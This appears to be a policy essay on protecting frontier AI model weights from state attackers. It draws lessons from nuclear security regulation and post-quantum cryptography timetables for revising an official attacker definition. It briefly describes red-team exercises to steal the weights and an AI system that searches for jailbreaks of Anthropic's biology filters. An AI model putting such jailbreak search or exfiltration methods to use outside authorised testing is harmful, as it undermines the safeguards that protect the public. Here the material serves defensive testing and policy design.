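Anthropic has made some progress towards isolated networks, which are an important part of such security. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and begun using some of the necessary controls. Most of the work went into measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and the prototype did not include matching physical security. The prototype therefore tests whether people can work under such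 conditions more than whether a state could get in.

The most direct test would be to hire a team with the resources RAND assigns to a standard state operation: 100 people, $10 million and a year. The team would try to steal a harmless file as large as the weights and stored under the same protection. It should have the best AI models available, without cyber safeguards, because a state might have equally capable ones. By the end of the year, though, attackers would have much better models than the ones the team started with.

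Shorter exercises could give each team some access at the start. One team might begin with an ordinary employee's account and another with control of a server at a cloud provider. A third might have a simulated zero-day, meaning the developer gives it access as though it had found an unknown flaw. This would partly make up for testers not having a state's secret exploits. If a team got past one layer of protection, the developer would learn whether the remaining layers could stop it. Repeating the exercises with newer AI models would show which layers weaken as attackers improve.

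A few failed attacks would be weak evidence that the weights are secure. If ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Human teams cannot make that many attempts, but AI can. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 300 runs on a similar network would cost about $50,000. The AI would tend to repeat its mistakes across runs, so they would count for less than 300 independent attempts. They also would not test defenses against bribery or burglary.

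Automated testing has already worked well on another of Anthropic's defences, its biology filters. Anthropic compared an AI system that searches for jailbreaks with people who had tried to break the filters for rewards. The AI matched or beat the best human result in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while people had needed weeks or months. Anthropic has not published a similar comparison for attacks on its weights.

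The developer's ability to notice a theft needs its own test. Without warning the security staff, testers could move a harmless file out at the highest speed the limits allow and record how long it takes someone to stop them. If copying the weights would take 18.5 days, a response within two days leaves a comfortable margin, while a response after 17 days does not. Reviewers with full internal access should run these tests at every site that holds the weights, including cloud companies' sites, and give the regulator the unredacted results.

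Researchers would also have to keep working under the new restrictions for several months, on real projects at full scale. The developer would record how much the restrictions slowed them down and how often they needed exceptions. If they needed a new outside connection every week, the network would soon no longer be isolated.

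## Can regulators revise the definition fast enough?

Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than its own defences. If that happens across the industry, real attackers could have much better AI models by the time a developer finishes building defences against the attacker in the official definition. Updating the definition helps only if the regulator can revise it, and developers can comply, before the revision is also out of date.

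Nuclear regulators and cryptographers have both had to plan for stronger attackers. The history of nuclear regulation shows that a revision can take a long time even when everyone agrees that the threat has grown. Cryptographers set deadlines years ahead, which works well until somebody makes an unexpected discovery.

### The nuclear revisions after September 2001

NRC staff review the terrorist threat twice a year, but the agency revised the design basis threat only twice between the late 1970s and 2006, according to GAO. The first revision added a vehicle bomb, after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. The second followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

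| Date | Step | Months since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | NRC staff send a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments | 16 |
| April 29, 2003 | The NRC orders plants to defend against the revised threat | 20 |
| October 29, 2004 | Deadline for plants to have their new defences in place | 38 |
| November 7, 2005 | The NRC publishes a proposed general rule for comment | 50 |
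| April 18, 2007 | The general rule takes effect | 67 |

The slow rulemaking did not delay the new defences, because the orders already bound the plants. The 2007 rule mostly turned those orders into general law, although the NRC also added the cyber threat. Congress had allowed 18 months for the rulemaking. CRS (2006), a Congressional Research Service report, calculated that this period would end in May 2007, and the NRC finished two months early. Other security orders issued after the attacks did not become general rules until NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), seven and a half years after the attacks.

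The delays that mattered for security were the 20 months the NRC took to settle on a new definition of the attacker and the 18 months it gave plants to prepare. Earlier orders had already made plants tighten access and train their guards better, but the plants still had to write new security plans, get them approved, put up barriers and hire more guards. The industry estimated that all its security improvements since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. By November 2005, two and a half years after the NRC ordered plants to meet the new definition, its inspectors had staged mock attacks at only 20 of those sites.

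The commissioners also expected a period of "regulatory stability", with no major changes to the security rules, so that plants could adjust. That was reasonable for an industry whose attackers change slowly. If a regulator of frontier AI promised such a pause, its definition of the reference adversary would go out of date before the pause ended.

### How industry views affected the threat

GAO criticised how the NRC chose its new attacker. The NRC's threat analysts collected industry comments while they were still studying the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the idea of an employee who joins an attack violently. It argued that some sites lacked the land to keep such a large bomb at a safe distance. Defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially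 and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the trade group had proposed and dropped several of the weapons. They kept the violent employee in the definition, along with one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners removed that weapon and another, and decided that plants could use background checks and psychological evaluations to reduce the danger from employees. They gave different reasons for their votes on the weapons. One commissioner thought only an enemy state would use them, while another wanted to know first whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.

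NRC officials said further analysis, not the industry's objections, had changed the analysts' minds. GAO did not disprove this, but pointed out that the intelligence had not changed. It recommended that a different office handle industry comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop.

In its reply, the NRC (2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement too much, and that their voting records explained their decisions well enough. It had deliberately consulted the industry during the threat analysis to improve security sooner, but had since returned to finishing its proposals before asking for comments. GAO later recorded that the process had changed further. The analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking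 any part in collecting comments, and another branch evaluates the comments first.

The NRC's defence of its haste is only partly convincing. The analysts sent out their draft in January 2003 and submitted the final version in April, so waiting until then to consult the industry would probably have added a few months to a 20-month process. By not waiting, the agency lost the ability to show that its description of the attacker came from intelligence alone. If it had waited, the commissioners could still have decided that some weapons were too expensive to defend against, but everyone with access to the documents would have seen that they were accepting a risk.

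A frontier AI regulator would find this separation harder. The NRC gets its intelligence from other government agencies, which don't have to pay for a plant's defences. Much of what an AI regulator needs to know about AI-assisted attackers comes from the companies that would have to pay for stronger defences. The regulator could reduce this dependence by having its own testers measure what the models can do, and by keeping those testers out of negotiations over what developers can afford.

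### How cryptographers plan for stronger attackers

Encryption protects data with a secret number called a key. In the simplest attack, someone tries every possible key. Adding one binary digit, or bit, to the key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the attacker's work. If the computing power an attacker can buy doubles every 18 months, each doubling cancels out one bit, so a designer can add 20 bits to get 30 more years of protection against this attack. Standards bodies can estimate when keys of a given length will become too short, and tell everyone years in advance when to stop using them.

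The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptography standards for the civilian US government, published such a timetable on October 27, 2026. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) describes how organisations should replace methods that a future quantum computer could break, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet. Somewhat longer keys would not make these methods secure against a powerful quantum computer, so NIST set end dates for the methods themselves. It will deprecate both at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), which means that organisations may still use them but accept some risk. NIST will disallow such methods altogether after 2035, EconoTimes reports in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

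An executive order from June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for federal agencies' most important systems, which must use the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. A hospital that buys equipment today can use these dates to avoid a device it would have to replace halfway through its life.

A similar timetable for AI could state that the reference adversary's model will get stronger by a set amount every six months. Developers would know in advance roughly what they had to withstand. But cryptographers agree on measuring an attacker's strength in computing steps, and nobody has an equally good unit for an attacker who uses AI.

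### The warning of December 2, 2026

Five weeks after NIST published its timetable, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA separately urged everyone who runs or supplies the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

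Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the advice the same day. A cryptography researcher quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

The agencies did not identify the affected systems. The NSA's guidance lists several methods for operators to find and remove, but none were already approved for national security systems. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, infers from the list that someone has weakened a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography, and cites an unnamed source for one widely used curve. The government has not confirmed this. Schneier also notes that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can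 yet use the weakness against a real system.

Anthropic had published a different result two days earlier. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers concluded the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in those standards, but told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for a new look at the projections behind them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

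### What a timetable can anticipate

NIST's dates allow for steady progress, such as cheaper computing and better quantum computers. When that progress speeds up a little, organisations can move the dates, as Google did in March 2026 when it brought its recommended deadline for the new encryption forward to 2029.

A mathematical discovery can come without any such trend. Suppose the best known attack on a method takes 2^128 steps, and attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months. After ten years, the method has lost about seven bits of security, which its designers could allow for. If someone then finds a shortcut that needs only 2^100 steps, the method loses 28 bits at once, as much as in 42 years of steady growth. Even 2^100 steps are far beyond any computer today, so the designers would still have time to replace the method, but their timetable would be wrong by decades.

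AI-assisted attackers can improve steadily or in sudden jumps. Open-weight models get better every few months, and a regulator can plan for that. But a jump like the one AISI saw with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would disrupt a fixed timetable for revising the definition.

The agencies could respond to the December discoveries within days partly because a replacement already existed. NIST had been publishing quantum-resistant standards since 2024, so the NSA only had to tell people to adopt them sooner. An AI regulator that suddenly strengthened its reference adversary might have no comparable defense to recommend. If no developer knows how to stop the new attacker, revising the definition faster would only reveal sooner that nobody meets the standard.

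Hurrying is risky even when a replacement exists. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade of the world's computers, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, could take down important systems. The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier, because cryptographers have studied the new methods for less time than the old ones and AI may find weaknesses in them too.

One answer is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an encryption method quickly when someone finds a flaw in it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) considers agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any one method. A frontier AI regulator could similarly test how long a developer takes to replace a filter, change every login key or move its model weights to a more secure network. The regulator would not need to predict the next attack to run this test.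 Agility helps less with hardware, because some protections are built into equipment for its whole working life.

### How much attackers improve between revisions

If steady growth doubles a model's time horizon every d months, it multiplies the horizon by 2^(T/d) over T months. AISI estimated d for hacking tasks at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

| Interval | Example | Growth if d = 4.7 | Growth if d = 8 |
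|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | Longest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | Meta's yearly review of its framework | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | Wait before most SAFE AI Act measures would start; time nuclear plants had to comply with the 2003 orders | 14 times | 4.8 times |
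| 24 months | Review interval suggested by the experts who led the drafting of the EU code | 34 times | 8 times |

If Congress wrote a description of the attacker's AI model into the SAFE AI Act itself, attackers' time horizons could be 14 times as long when most of the Act took effect 18 months later. The regulator could instead write the description at the end of those 18 months. The description would then be current, but developers would have had no duty based on it until then and would need more time to comply.

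Anthropic's Risk Reports come often enough to keep up with growth of this kind, but frequent reports don't guarantee frequent revisions to the definition. The NRC's staff reviewed the threat every six months for decades, yet the agency revised its definition of the threat only twice.

The time needed to write and comply with each revision adds to the delay. Suppose a regulator revises its definition every six months, takes three months to analyse the evidence and write the new text, and gives developers six months to comply. Just before each new version becomes binding, developers are still following a definition based on evidence that is 15 months old. Over those 15 months, attackers' time horizons will have grown about ninefold at the faster rate, or almost fourfold at the slower one. Halving the time for compliance would shorten the delay as much as halving the interval between revisions.

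### Why a longer time horizon is not the same as more danger

A time horizon measures task length, so a model with 14 times the time horizon is not necessarily 14 times as dangerous. An increase from one minute to 14 would matter little to a company with decent security, but an increase from two hours to 28 could matter a great deal, because a human expert needs about 20 hours to complete an attack on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks. At the slower rate, a two-hour time horizon would grow to only about ten hours in 18 months. The danger may therefore change little for a year and then jump when models can carry out a whole attack. The danger also depends on how many people have the model, how much computing they can pay for, what they want and how well the target defends itself.

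The formula becomes less reliable the further ahead a regulator uses it. The faster estimate gives a time horizon about twice as long as the slower one after one year, and almost 40 times as long after five. Over those five years, a two-hour time horizon would grow to about 360 hours (nine weeks of full-time work) at the slower rate, or about 14,000 hours (seven years) at the faster one. No tester could time experts on a seven-year task. AISI's estimate of the doubling time also fell by 40% in three months. Growth could slow if computing became scarce, or speed up if someone found a better way to train models.

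A regulator can reasonably use the trend to choose a margin for the next revision and then measure again, but it should not write a rule that assumes five years of growth.

### Emergency orders

An emergency order is the obvious response to a sudden discovery. In 2003, the NRC went from a draft to binding orders in about three months, whereas its rule took 17 months from proposal to taking effect. An AI regulator with similar powers could require developers to fix a newly discovered weakness within days.

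Developers can't plan for such orders and may have to abandon work they have just paid for. The orders can also be unfair. In 2003 the nuclear industry saw the draft and changed it, but the NRC did not publish a proposed rule for public comment until a year after the plants' deadline. An order can single out one company, as the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic did in June 2026.

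The same security requirement can be harder for some companies to meet than others. One NRC commissioner wanted nuclear plants to defend against a larger vehicle bomb, but would have exempted sites without enough land for the barriers. A small AI developer might ask for a similar exemption because it couldn't afford stronger security. If its model is as dangerous as its competitors', the exemption would give attackers an easier target. The regulator should therefore offer help or more time only to developers whose models would do less harm if stolen.

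Emergency orders should end automatically after a few months unless the regulator adopts them through its normal procedure. The NRC's orders ran for four years before a general rule replaced them. With a firm end date, the regulator could still act at once, but would soon have to publish its reasons and hear from people outside the industry.

### Delegated standards

Congress could instead put a general description of the attacker in the law and let a technical body fill in the details. The nuclear rule works this way. The NRC can update its secret documents on weapons and equipment after its regular threat reviews without amending the rule, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text. In 2007 the NRC widened that scope by changing a phrase about the attackers' weapons from "up to and including" to "including".

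If a law describes the attackers as ten professionals with $1 million and does not mention AI, a developer could argue that a regulator who assumes they also have a powerful model has gone beyond the law. Lawmakers can prevent this by saying in the law from the start that the attackers have whatever AI models such people can obtain, and by letting the regulator choose the model.

Delegated standards are more predictable than emergency orders because developers know who will update the details and when. But developers don't know what the updates will require, and if the details are secret, the people affected by a failure may never learn what they were. A frontier AI regulator could publish more than the NRC does. Anyone can look up the best open-weight model, so naming it in a standard wouldn't help attackers. The regulator could keep only undisclosed weaknesses secret, like those of December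 2026, and show even these to the developers who have to fix them. Otherwise, as Soghoian describes, security experts have to work from hints that may be wrong.

Large developers would still have more influence over a technical body than small developers or the public, because they employ more people who understand the tests. The body could address much of GAO's criticism of the NRC by publishing every comment it receives and the reason for every change it makes afterward.

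### Licences that expire

Revising the definition does little good if models approved under the old one stay approved indefinitely. If licences expire, developers must pass the current test to keep offering their models. At AISI's faster rate, attackers' time horizons could grow almost sixfold between tests with a 12-month licence, or 2.4 times with a six-month licence.

Developers would know the date of their next test, but not how strong an attacker it would assume. They might hesitate to sign long contracts with customers if they could lose their licence halfway through. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the new definition several months before it applied.

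Whether a revision treats developers fairly depends on when their licences expire. If one developer's licence expires the day after a revision and a competitor's expires 11 months later, the competitor can sell a less protected model for almost a year. A common expiry date would treat them equally, but the regulator would have to test every developer at once. It would need far more testers than the NRC, which takes three years to stage mock attacks at every plant.

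If the regulator fell behind, a licence's expiry date might have no effect. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. Congress would have to write an exception for AI to make licences expire on schedule, and a developer could then lose its licence because of a backlog it did not cause. A fairer exception would let the model stay on the market during a delay but limit access to vetted customers.

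The regulator also can't use expiry to recall an open-weight model. It would have to judge the model before release, against the attackers it expects over the whole period people might use the model, and the growth formula is unreliable that far ahead.
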